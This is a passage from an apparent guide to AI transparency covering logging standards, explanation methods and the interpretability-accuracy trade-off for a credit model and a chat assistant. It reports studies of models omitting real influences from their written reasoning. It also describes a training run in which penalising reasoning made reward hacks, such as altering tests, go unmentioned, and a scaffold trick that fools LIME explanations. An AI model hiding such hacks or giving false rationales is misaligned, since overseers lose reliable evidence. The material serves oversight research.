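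Limiting the audience is less effective for protecting privacy, because the harm can occur inside the company. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff who gather information about a dataset may become able to identify people in it. Staff can also copy sensitive data to a place with weak access controls in the process. The lender should therefore give totals instead of describing individual applicants, and use invented people as examples, even in internal files.

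A company should withhold a detail for security reasons only if it helps attackers more than honest readers. Knowing that the chat assistant makes mistakes about recent tax changes is useful to anyone filing a return and of little use to an attacker. The exact wording that gets a request past the assistant's filter mainly helps attackers, so the company should give it to the engineers who can fix the filter and keep it off the public page. If the company cites security as a reason to hide the tax problem, it is probably protecting its sales.

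### Which events to log, and for whom

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, groups the events that trigger a log entry by where they come from:

- Operation: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring: signs of unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and drift in the model.
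- Human oversight: interventions by the people who supervise the system.

For the credit model, a missing debt figure is an operational event, a rise in declines among one age group is a monitoring event, and an officer's override is an oversight event.

The draft separates required from recommended information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, severity, time stamps and the component involved. A log should also show whether the system tried again after an error, what it fell back on, and whether it notified the user. It should include user identities only where privacy permits.

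The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, the European counterpart, requires providers to design systems that can record events automatically throughout their life. The log has to help people identify new risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help deployers monitor its operation. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data have extra requirements, such as recording when each session started and ended.

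None of those purposes concerns the person affected by a decision. The draft defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A credit log could meet that definition by showing that the approved version of the model ran on a valid application. An applicant wants to know that the model deducted 55 points for her debts, and the lender has to add a field to the log to record that.

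How long to keep logs depends on the harm. The European draft requires providers to examine the hazardous situations they have identified and, if any of the harm is irreversible, to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. For example, an applicant might lose her job because she couldn't borrow money for a car, and discover a year later that the lender had used the wrong debt figure. A log that the lender deleted after six months would be no help to her. VDE's summary of the international draft, however, warns against keeping everything indefinitely and reserves long-term storage for logs that a law or regulator requires.

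Most of these choices have to come before the engineers build the system, because software can't recover a value that it never stored. The lender in section 2 learned this when it found that its system overwrote debt figures each month. The problem is worse for a chat assistant, because by the next day the web pages it consulted may have changed and the company may have replaced the model. If another company supplies the model, the contract also has to require the supplier to report the version number and any errors.

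ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that an event's relevance can change over time. The European draft accordingly has a subclause on continually reassessing which events to log. Engineers can prepare by making the list of recorded events easy to change and giving every entry a version number, so that investigators know what the system was recording at the time.

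Recording everything from the start would avoid the guesswork but cause other problems. ISO/IEC notes that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. A complete log of a chat assistant would also contain whatever people tell it about their health, money and families. Both drafts address protection and privacy, and the international one has separate provisions on access for users, providers and third parties. According to VDE, third parties such as outside auditors get access only if they have permission, can keep the logs secure and will delete them when they no longer need them.

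### One limitation in three documents

The chat assistant is not a high-risk system, so the software company would follow the logging standards by choice. Suppose the assistant's training data end in March 2026 and several tax rules changed afterwards. The company asks the assistant 200 questions about the new rules. The assistant gets 130 wrong (65%) with web search off and 18 wrong (9%) with it on.

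The public documentation has to help people decide whether to rely on the assistant. Under "Limitations" in NIST's default profile, the company writes: "The model's training data end in March 2026. Without web search, it answered 130 of 200 questions about later tax changes incorrectly. Check the tax authority's website before you choose a form."

The 9% figure doesn't fit that template because the search tool is not part of the model. But it is the more useful figure for most people, because they use the assistant with search on. So the company publishes it on a system page, under the functional limitations from ISO/IEC 12792, and adds that search sometimes fails. The company doesn't name its search supplier or explain how it ranks results, since neither would change what a reader should do.

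One of the company's business customers is a payroll firm that has built the assistant into its help page. The firm controls settings that the public can't touch, so its instructions describe actions:

- Keep web search on for questions about tax.
- With each answer, the assistant sends a signal that indicates whether search worked. If it did not, show the notice "This answer may be out of date".
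- Have your page confirm to the assistant that the notice appeared.
- Do not use the assistant to file a form that no person has checked.
- Report wrong answers with the conversation number.

The fourth instruction describes a precluded use. The payroll firm also receives the full test results, including the questions, under a confidentiality agreement. The company keeps the questions off the public page because it wants to reuse them, and a later model might learn the answers from the web.

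On 3 November the assistant recommends an old form to one of the payroll firm's users. The log contains this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 3 November 2026, 14:02; number 48213 |
| Versions | Model 4.1; standing instructions 17 |
| Event | Tax question; search timed out after 5 seconds |
| Fallback | Answer from the model alone |
| Signal to customer's page | Sent |
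| Confirmation of notice | Not received |

When the user complains, the company can see that search failed, that the assistant sent the signal, and that the payroll firm's page probably never displayed the notice. The last field would be easy to forget because it records something that did not happen, but prEN 18229-1 counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. The engineers could log the missing notice only because they had designed the page to send a confirmation.

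The entry leaves out the user's question and the assistant's answer, which mentioned her salary. This protects her privacy, but the company can't tell from the log whether the answer was wrong. It has to ask her for a copy, and could reasonably offer a button that attaches the conversation to a complaint. The payroll firm can see entries from its own page but not from other customers' pages.

The company can also use the log to tell when the documentation needs updating. If search fails in 2% of conversations about the new rules, the assistant should give wrong answers in about 10% of those conversations (0.98 × 9% + 0.02 × 65%), which is close to the published 9%. If the supplier has problems and search failures rise to 20%, the error rate roughly doubles to 20%. The company would then have to correct the system page, even though the model and its own documentation had not changed.

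## Choosing how a system will explain its outputs

The lender's log can store every deduction behind a score, but an applicant needs a reason she can understand and use. Engineers can take that reason straight from the log if the lender uses a points system, but for a neural network or a chat assistant they have to choose a method for producing it. Some popular methods explain something other than what the reader asked about. NIST has published principles for judging explanations, and ISO/IEC and IEEE have classified the methods.

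### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed principles for systems that have to be explainable. They accept that some systems don't need to be.

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation.
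- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle is easy to meet because it sets no standard of quality. The lender's letter about four months in a job would meet it. The letter is also meaningful, since anyone can understand it, but it fails on explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness as described in section 1. Engineers choosing a method should focus most on explanation accuracy, because a clear explanation can have nothing to do with the decision.

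The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. If a lender declines an applicant because its data still includes a loan she has repaid, the decision is wrong, but a letter that cites her debts as the reason would still explain it accurately.

An accurate explanation can be too detailed for its reader. Phillips and colleagues point out that a neuroscience professor describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate, and that a tornado warning works without explaining why forecasters issued it. A loan applicant likewise doesn't need the lender's whole formula, so a short letter can leave out detail as long as it doesn't misstate the reason for the decision.

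A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways. The input may be outside its domain, such as a picture of an apple given to a bird classifier, or the system's confidence may be too low, as with a blurry picture of a bird. For the credit model, a business loan application would be outside the domain, while the first-time borrowers whom the lender already refers to a loan officer are low-confidence cases. Explaining the score in either case would only make an unreliable number seem more reliable.

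### Describing the need before picking a method

ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists seven properties of an explanation need. The table restates each one as a question the lender could answer before designing its decline letter.

| Property | Question for the decline letter |
|---|---|
| Expertise of the audience | Does the reader know anything about credit scoring? |
| Activity in which the need arises | Is she reading alone at home or talking to a loan officer? |
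| Scope | Does she want to know about her own refusal or the whole model? |
| Completeness | Does she need every deduction or only the main ones? |
| Depth | Should the letter also cover why debts predict missed payments? |
| Reasoning path | Should it start from her figures or work back from the result? |
| Implicit or explicit | Should it state the reason or let her find it, for example with a calculator? |

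The choice of method depends most on the scope of the explanation. A *local* explanation describes how the model reached a single prediction, and a *global* one describes how it determines predictions in general. An applicant needs a local explanation, but an examiner checking the model for unlawful discrimination needs a global one, because the examiner could read a hundred decline letters without noticing a pattern.

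TS 6254 then groups the methods into four families.

- Empirical analysis studies what the system does. Engineers break its results down by type of case, examine its errors, or remove a component and measure what changes, which engineers call ablation.
- Post-hoc methods analyse a model after training, and can be local or global.
- Inherently interpretable components are parts that people can read directly, such as the lender's points table.
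- Architecture- and task-driven methods change the system so that it produces more information on the way to its output, for example by splitting one task into several steps.

A product can combine these families of explanation methods. The choice is also limited by access to the model. A lender that rents a model and can only send it loan applications can still use the many post-hoc methods that require only inputs and outputs, but it cannot examine the model's parameters.

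IEEE 2894, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covers similar topics. IEEE approved it in February 2024, before ISO and IEC published TS 6254. It matches types of explanation method to the application scenarios they suit but, as a guide, does not require any of them. Its most useful addition is a set of measures for rating explanation tools on accuracy, privacy and security.

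An accurate explanation can still reveal too much about a model. The lender's planned "what if" calculator might reproduce the model's scores perfectly, but a competitor could use it to rebuild the whole points table in an afternoon by changing one input at a time and noting each new score. Phillips and colleagues warn that many explanations together can expose proprietary details, although a single one may reveal little. The lender could limit the number of queries or round the scores, but rounding would make the answers less accurate for honest applicants.

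### An additive scoring model

The lender's points system is an additive scoring model:

score = 640 + points for debts + points for credit history + …

Lenders often set the points by fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to past loans. They then rescale the result so that a given number of points always changes the odds of repayment by the same factor. Suppose 640 points stands for odds of 16 to 1 and each 40-point drop halves the odds. The cut-off of 600 stands for odds of 8 to 1, or an 11% risk of default. The applicant with 571 points has odds of about 4.8 to 1, or a 17% risk.

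Because the model only adds, the applicant's debts lower her score by 55 points regardless of her credit history. The list of deductions is the calculation itself, so anyone can check the explanation by adding them up. No post-hoc explanation of a neural network can be checked this simply.

An additive model can still produce useless explanations if its inputs are obscure. The draft of TS 6254 notes that a model's input feature may not correspond to anything the user entered, because several layers of processing can separate the two. If the lender bought a "financial stability index" from a supplier and assigned it points in the score, a letter that cited a low index would be accurate, but the applicant would not know what to do about it.

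A purely additive model also can't represent interactions between inputs. Heavy debts may be much more dangerous for someone with an irregular income, and a model that adds separate points for each will miss this. Engineers can add a combined input for the pair, but each addition makes the model harder to follow. Testing is needed to determine whether the simpler model is less accurate.

### Shapley values

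Suppose the lender tries a neural network that estimates the risk of default from income and debt. The network has no list of deductions, so engineers need another way to divide its output between the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a widely used tool, treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

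The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is how much the output changes when *i* also becomes known. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from revealing *i*, across all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

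For one applicant, the network's estimate is 0.20 with neither input, 0.30 with her income alone, 0.40 with her debt alone, and 0.60 with both. The two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each weight is one half.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

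The two values add up to 0.40, which is exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.60. Much of the method's appeal is that it leaves no part of the result unexplained. But the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The network can't run with a blank input, so a common solution is to fill in unknown values with other people's data. "Nothing known" is then the network's average estimate across a comparison group, which somebody has to choose, and "debt known" is the average when the applicant's debt is combined with each of those people's incomes. If the lender compares her with approved borrowers instead of all applicants, the starting risk will probably be lower and the contributions will change, even though her application and the network are the same. Some combinations may also be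 impossible, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the network's output for them means very little.

In an additive model the order makes no difference, and the Shapley value of an input is its points minus the comparison group's average for that input. The 35 and 4 points in section 3, which came from comparing an applicant with people who only just passed, are therefore Shapley values with the sign reversed.

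### What the applicant still doesn't know

A letter that lists "income 0.15, debt 0.25" would leave out most of what the applicant needs, including the interaction between the two factors. Income alone adds 0.10, debt alone adds 0.20, and the remaining 0.10 appears only when the two occur together. The method splits that 0.10 equally between them, so nobody can recover it from the two values.

The letter could also lead her to a bad decision, because a Shapley value is one input's share of a particular result, and subtracting it doesn't predict what the result would be if that input changed. Suppose the lender declines anyone whose risk is above one in three. She might subtract the 0.25 for her debts from 0.60, get 0.35, and conclude that paying them off wouldn't be enough. But with her income and other people's debts, the network's average estimate is 0.30, which is under the limit, so lower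 debts might well get her the loan.

A loan applicant who is given Shapley values cannot tell from them whether the lender had the right figure for her debts, or whether her income was too low or too irregular. Shapley values are more useful to an engineer who has thousands of applications to compare. If postcode contributes heavily to the results for many of them, the engineer has good reason to investigate.

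### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would have caught the train by arriving 15 minutes earlier. For a rejected application *x*, the software searches for the application *x′* that the model would approve with the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the original. The software can do this with any model it can run.

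The applicant with 571 points needs 29 more. Suppose the deduction for debts falls from 55 to 26 when payments take up 36% of income instead of 50%. The lender could then write: "If your debt payments had been 36% of your income instead of 50%, you would have scored 600 and we would have approved the loan." Unlike the Shapley values, this explanation gives her a target and includes the 50% figure the model used.

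A longer credit history would not be enough by itself, since removing the 14-point deduction raises her score only to 585. With that deduction gone, however, she would pass once the deduction for debts fell to 40. So there are at least two counterfactuals, and the software needs a way to compare their sizes. When defining the distance, an engineer has to decide whether a few years' wait is a bigger change than paying off another few thousand dollars, because no formula can settle that. The engineer also has to rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

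According to Phillips and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation often consists of a single instance, even when widely different ones exist. This can create a legal problem. The applicant in section 3 lost 30 points for debts and 25 for a missed payment, but needed only 15 more points. A search for a counterfactual might return a modest cut in his debts and omit the missed payment, which is probably one of the principal reasons the American rule requires lenders to disclose.

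Counterfactuals don't necessarily reveal how a model works. This helps a lender protect its formula but makes counterfactuals weak evidence for an examiner, since a discriminatory model can generate reasonable-looking advice for every applicant it declines. They can also go out of date. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off her debts, 36% may no longer be enough, so the letter should state how long the target holds.

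### How post-hoc explanations disagree and mislead

Post-hoc methods often run the model on selected inputs and summarise the results. Two methods that select different inputs can rank the reasons for the same output differently, even if both calculate correctly.

Suppose the lender's network uses a missed payment and two figures about credit cards, the balance and the monthly payment, which contain nearly the same information. The starting risk is 0.20. Either card figure raises it by 0.20, but the other then adds nothing. The missed payment always adds 0.10, so the final risk is 0.50. Three reasonable methods give these contributions:

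| Method | Card balance | Card payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input to the starting point by itself | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Remove each input from the complete set | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A lender that adds inputs would cite the cards in its letter to the applicant, one that removes them would cite only the missed payment, and one that uses Shapley values would cite three equal reasons. If the engineers treat the two card figures as one input, all three methods give 0.20 for the cards and 0.10 for the missed payment. Engineers should therefore look for overlapping inputs before using any of these methods.

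An organisation can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. LIME, another popular tool, explains a decision by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fitting a simple model to the results. It then reports which inputs carry the most weight in the simple model. Phillips and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues defeated this approach by building a scaffold around a classifier. The scaffold left the classifier's decisions on all the real data unchanged but gave different outputs for the altered copies.

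A dishonest lender could use the same trick to hide a rule that declines everyone from certain postcodes. The scaffold would apply the postcode rule to real applicants and a harmless income rule to LIME's artificial ones. LIME would then attribute the decision to income, because its calculations, though correct, would be based on a rule that no real applicant faced.

Phillips and colleagues also report fairwashing, a technique by Aivodji and colleagues that produces interpretable models that approximate the original but are much fairer. An organisation could present these models as the explanation for its decisions. An approximation made in good faith can also mislead. If a model refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and those postcodes are mostly poor, a simple rule about income might match 95 of every 100 decisions and still give the wrong reason for nearly every refusal. Agreement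 with the model's decisions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Better tests change something and measure the effect. Phillips and colleagues describe several that researchers developed for image classifiers:

- Delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and measure how far the classification score falls.
- Remove those pixels from the data, retrain the system and measure how much accuracy it loses.
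- Randomise part of the network and see whether the explanation changes.

The last test is a good first check because a failure is easy to interpret. If an explanation stays the same after engineers scramble the model, it can't depend much on what the model learned. For the credit network, engineers could replace the top-ranked input with an ordinary value and see whether the predicted risk changes more than when they replace a low-ranked input. None of these tests would reliably catch a scaffold, since they also feed the model altered inputs. An examiner who suspects deception needs access to the deployed system and its real decisions.

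### Why a chat assistant's reason may not be its rationale

The chat assistant can produce an explanation without LIME because users can ask it for one. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation, in which the system also asked questions. Holding such a conversation is now easy for a system, but making its explanations accurate is still hard.

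A language model generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far. When a user asks why the assistant recommended form B, the model produces an answer that fits the conversation, including that recommendation. It has no stored record of the computation that led to form B, and it could justify form A just as fluently if the conversation showed form A as the recommendation instead. So the answer may justify the recommendation without explaining how the model arrived at it.

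Phillips and colleagues compared human explanations with their four principles and concluded that people's accounts of their own judgments are also largely unreliable. A loan officer who overrules the credit model may sincerely give the wrong reason for doing so. This is a reason to log what the officer saw and did, but it doesn't justify accepting a lower standard from the assistant.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation produced afterwards, because the model generates the answer partly from it. But the reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. For example, if a user mentions that her accountant favours form B, the remark might sway the assistant towards form B even though its written reasoning discusses only the tax rules.

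### Testing whether written reasoning mentions the real influence

To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers can ask it the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a 2025 Anthropic study, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers. For some types of hint, their reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time.

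*Lie to Me* (2026) describes other experiments, in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step. The paper concludes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. It also reports a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

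The answer a user sees may leave out influences that appear in the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis that found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. If both figures cover the same cases, then in at least 58.9% of them the reasoning mentioned an influence that the answer omitted. Counting keywords is crude, because a text can contain the right word without indicating that the hint had any influence. The 87.5% is also not evidence of progress from 25%, since the models, hints and measures differ. The software company's users may miss evidence if they read only the answer, while an engineer with access to the reasoning would have it.

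These tests cover only influences that someone thought to plant. They can show that a model's reasoning is incomplete, but a good result doesn't prove that the reasoning given for a particular tax answer is complete.

### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, even when it is meant to improve that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes.

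The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

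If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of silent hacks grew more than the percentages show. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 were silent. At the end there would be 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent, roughly four times as many. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer and fewer words about cheating and might have concluded that the model had improved.

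In a similar Google run used for comparison, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa cited the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The software company could easily repeat the mistake while trying to meet a transparency requirement, for example by showing users the assistant's reasoning and training the model to make that reasoning look careful and consistent with company policy. The reasoning would be more presentable, but engineers would lose some of their best evidence about what the assistant does. It is safer not to score the reasoning during training and to have the assistant write a separate explanation for users, which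 engineers can compare with the reasoning. Cheng adds that some models, particularly Google's, are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to. Engineers can conclude less from what such a model leaves out.

### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, offers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. One technique is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, researchers in 2026 used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep generating reasoning as if they were still deciding. Reasoning generated after that point is a justification of the answer, even if it looks like the rationale for choosing it.

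Other methods represent a network's internal state in terms of human concepts. Phillips and colleagues describe one called TCAV, which represents the state as a weighted mix of these concepts. Researchers have used it to find out, for example, how much colours influenced an image classifier's results.

A probe can show that information is present in the network without showing that the network used it. To establish that it did, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. In the tax example, engineers could look for an internal pattern that corresponds to the accountant's opinion, suppress it and check whether the assistant still recommends form B. This gives them evidence about one suspected influence, but not a complete list of reasons to send to a user. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model may not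 have.

### Making the reason part of the design

If the software company needs a real rationale for its tax recommendations, it can change the product so that a readable step makes the choice. The language model would ask the user a few questions and fill in fields such as "self-employed" and "rental income". Ordinary software would then look up the right form in a table of rules. The explanation would list the fields and the rule that applied. This design would make the explanation a real rationale, because nothing else affects the choice of form.

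The model could still misunderstand the user, perhaps by treating a hobby as self-employment, but she would see "Self-employed: yes" on the screen and could correct it. TS 6254 lists methods of this kind under "multi-step processing" and "rationale-based processing", and has separate headings for systems that generate a rationale as an extra output. The distinction matters to a buyer because a rationale generated alongside an answer may not have influenced the answer.

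This design suits narrow questions with known rules, but nobody could write such a table for recipes or career advice. For those topics, the company can list the web pages the assistant retrieved so the user can check the answer against them. The list shows what the assistant had available, but not which parts it relied on.

For the lender and the software company, the choice of method depends on the reader and what they want to do:

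| Audience and purpose | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant looking for an error | Principal deductions from the additive model, with the figures used | Doesn't show how much would have to change |
| Declined applicant who wants to qualify | One or more counterfactuals with changes she can make | May leave out a principal reason; goes out of date |
| Loan officer deciding whether to overrule | Deductions on the screen, with a warning when the case is outside the model's limits | Depends on the system recognising its limits |
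| Engineer looking for faults in a credit network | Error analysis, ablation and Shapley values, with overlapping inputs grouped | Results depend on the comparison group |
| Examiner checking for discrimination | The points formula, or for a network, tests on real decisions by group | Requires access to the deployed system |
| Chat user choosing a tax form | The facts recorded and the rule applied | Works only where someone can write the rules |
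| Chat user with an open question | Links to the sources retrieved | Doesn't show which source the answer relied on |
| Engineer investigating a chat answer | Unscored written reasoning, altered prompts and probes | Can miss influences that nobody thought to test |

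## Weighing explainability against performance

The lender's points system gives exact reasons for every score, but a neural network might make fewer mistakes. NIST acknowledges in its framework that organisations might face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to make the choice in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

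Testing can show that a lender's neural network makes 40 fewer errors in 10,000 cases than a more explainable model, but the lender must still judge whether avoiding those errors matters more than letting applicants check the reasons for a refusal. NIST says only that a trade-off might arise. A company that picks an opaque model because it assumes that accuracy requires giving up explainability has not checked whether this is true in its own case.

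### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her reasons is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people are affected.

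Rudin's other main reason is that opaque models often perform little better. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and debts. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the interpretable and opaque entries performed equally well.

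She also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), so a complicated model may do worse in use than in testing.

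Rudin's work on power failures in New York City suggests that interpretability can improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team could interpret the results, find faults in the data and correct them.

### Many models fit the same data

Rudin's explanation for these results is the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into modelling in 2001 to describe sets of models with similar error rates. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close enough to the best one's:

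error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

The organisation chooses a margin, ε, and considers the set of models whose error rates are within ε of the best model's. If a lender's best network gets 8.0% of cases wrong and ε is half a percentage point, an additive model that gets 8.4% wrong belongs to the set.

Credit data probably allow a large Rashomon set, meaning many models that predict about equally well. Whether someone repays depends partly on events that no application form can record, such as losing a job next year. No model can predict these well, so many different models reach roughly the same limit on accuracy. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains a model simple enough to read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports some support for this, including proofs that noisy processes tend to produce many good models in specific cases, and findings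 that large Rashomon sets tend to occur where simple, accurate models exist. Neither result guarantees that the lender's data allow such a model, so the lender has to search for one.

The same effect complicates the case for interpretable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. Suppose the lender fits two such models, and each is wrong in 8.4% of cases. One deducts 55 points for an applicant's debts and 14 for her short credit history, while the other deducts 30 and 39. Both give her a score of 571, and both would produce a faithful letter, but her main problem would be debt in one letter and credit history in the other. Since the choice of model determines what she will try to change, the lender needs a better reason for choosing one than that the software found it first.

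### Replies to Rudin

The label "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". An additive model with 300 inputs has a readable structure, but it is too long for a loan officer to read in practice. Rudin would probably agree, since she recommends models with few terms, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once.

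According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a more complex model can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex and there are enough data, spread widely enough, to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when the result depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. But these models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (data in rows and columns), particularly on small datasets.

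Rudin's alternative, interpretable models, cannot replace every use of post-hoc methods. According to the survey of language methods, post-hoc methods are valuable in legal proceedings, where someone may need to explain a model after it has been used. A court examining a loan refusal from last year needs to understand the model that made the decision, even if the lender should have used a different one.

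Rudin concedes interpretable models take more work. Finding the best small set of rules or scoring points is a hard computational problem, and experts have to decide what "interpretable" means in their field. She thinks the effort is worthwhile because a flawed high-stakes model costs more than an analyst's time. This seems right for a lender that refuses thousands of applications a year, though a small firm may have nobody who can do the work.

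She also wrote that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a black-box model. Her experience covered healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Because much of the data in those fields fits in tables, her experience is good evidence about the credit model but weak evidence about the chat assistant.

### Comparisons on tabular data

The broadest direct test is *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, it found no strict trade-off for tabular data. High accuracy did not require an opaque model, though this doesn't mean the additive models were the most accurate on every dataset.

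The performance gap between interpretable and opaque models depends on the dataset and on which interpretable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with other models on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, XNNTab scored 0.752 and the best opaque model 0.751. On the other six, the best opaque model led the best interpretable one by between 0.004 and 0.064. Logistic regression sometimes came close to the leading models, but on one dataset it scored 0.358 against 0.974 for the leader. A company that tries only logistic regression could therefore conclude that interpretability requires a large loss of performance, when another interpretable model would have done much better. The comparison also relies on the designers' judgement that XNNTab is interpretable.

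In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) tested a compromise between explainability and performance. Their hybrid model starts with a logistic regression and adds a correction from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

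| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults in Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| Bank account ownership in four East African countries | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

In Taiwan the simple model was clearly worse. This fits a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, cited by Kanziga and colleagues, in which combining models raised AUC by 3 to 5 points. But logistic regression is one of the simplest models available, and an additive model that can fit curves might close much of the gap. AUC also measures ranking across all scores, so the lender can't convert 0.057 into a number of wrong decisions at its cut-off of 600.

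The hybrid recovers the accuracy, but how readable it is varies from person to person. Kanziga and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

ρ = regression's estimate / (regression's estimate + size of the correction)

If the regression puts an applicant's risk at 0.60 and the correction is 0.05, ρ is 0.92 and the prediction counts as fully interpretable. If the estimate is 0.20 and the correction is 0.10, ρ is 0.67, and the prediction counts as driven by the opaque part because ρ is below 0.7. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese cases were fully interpretable.

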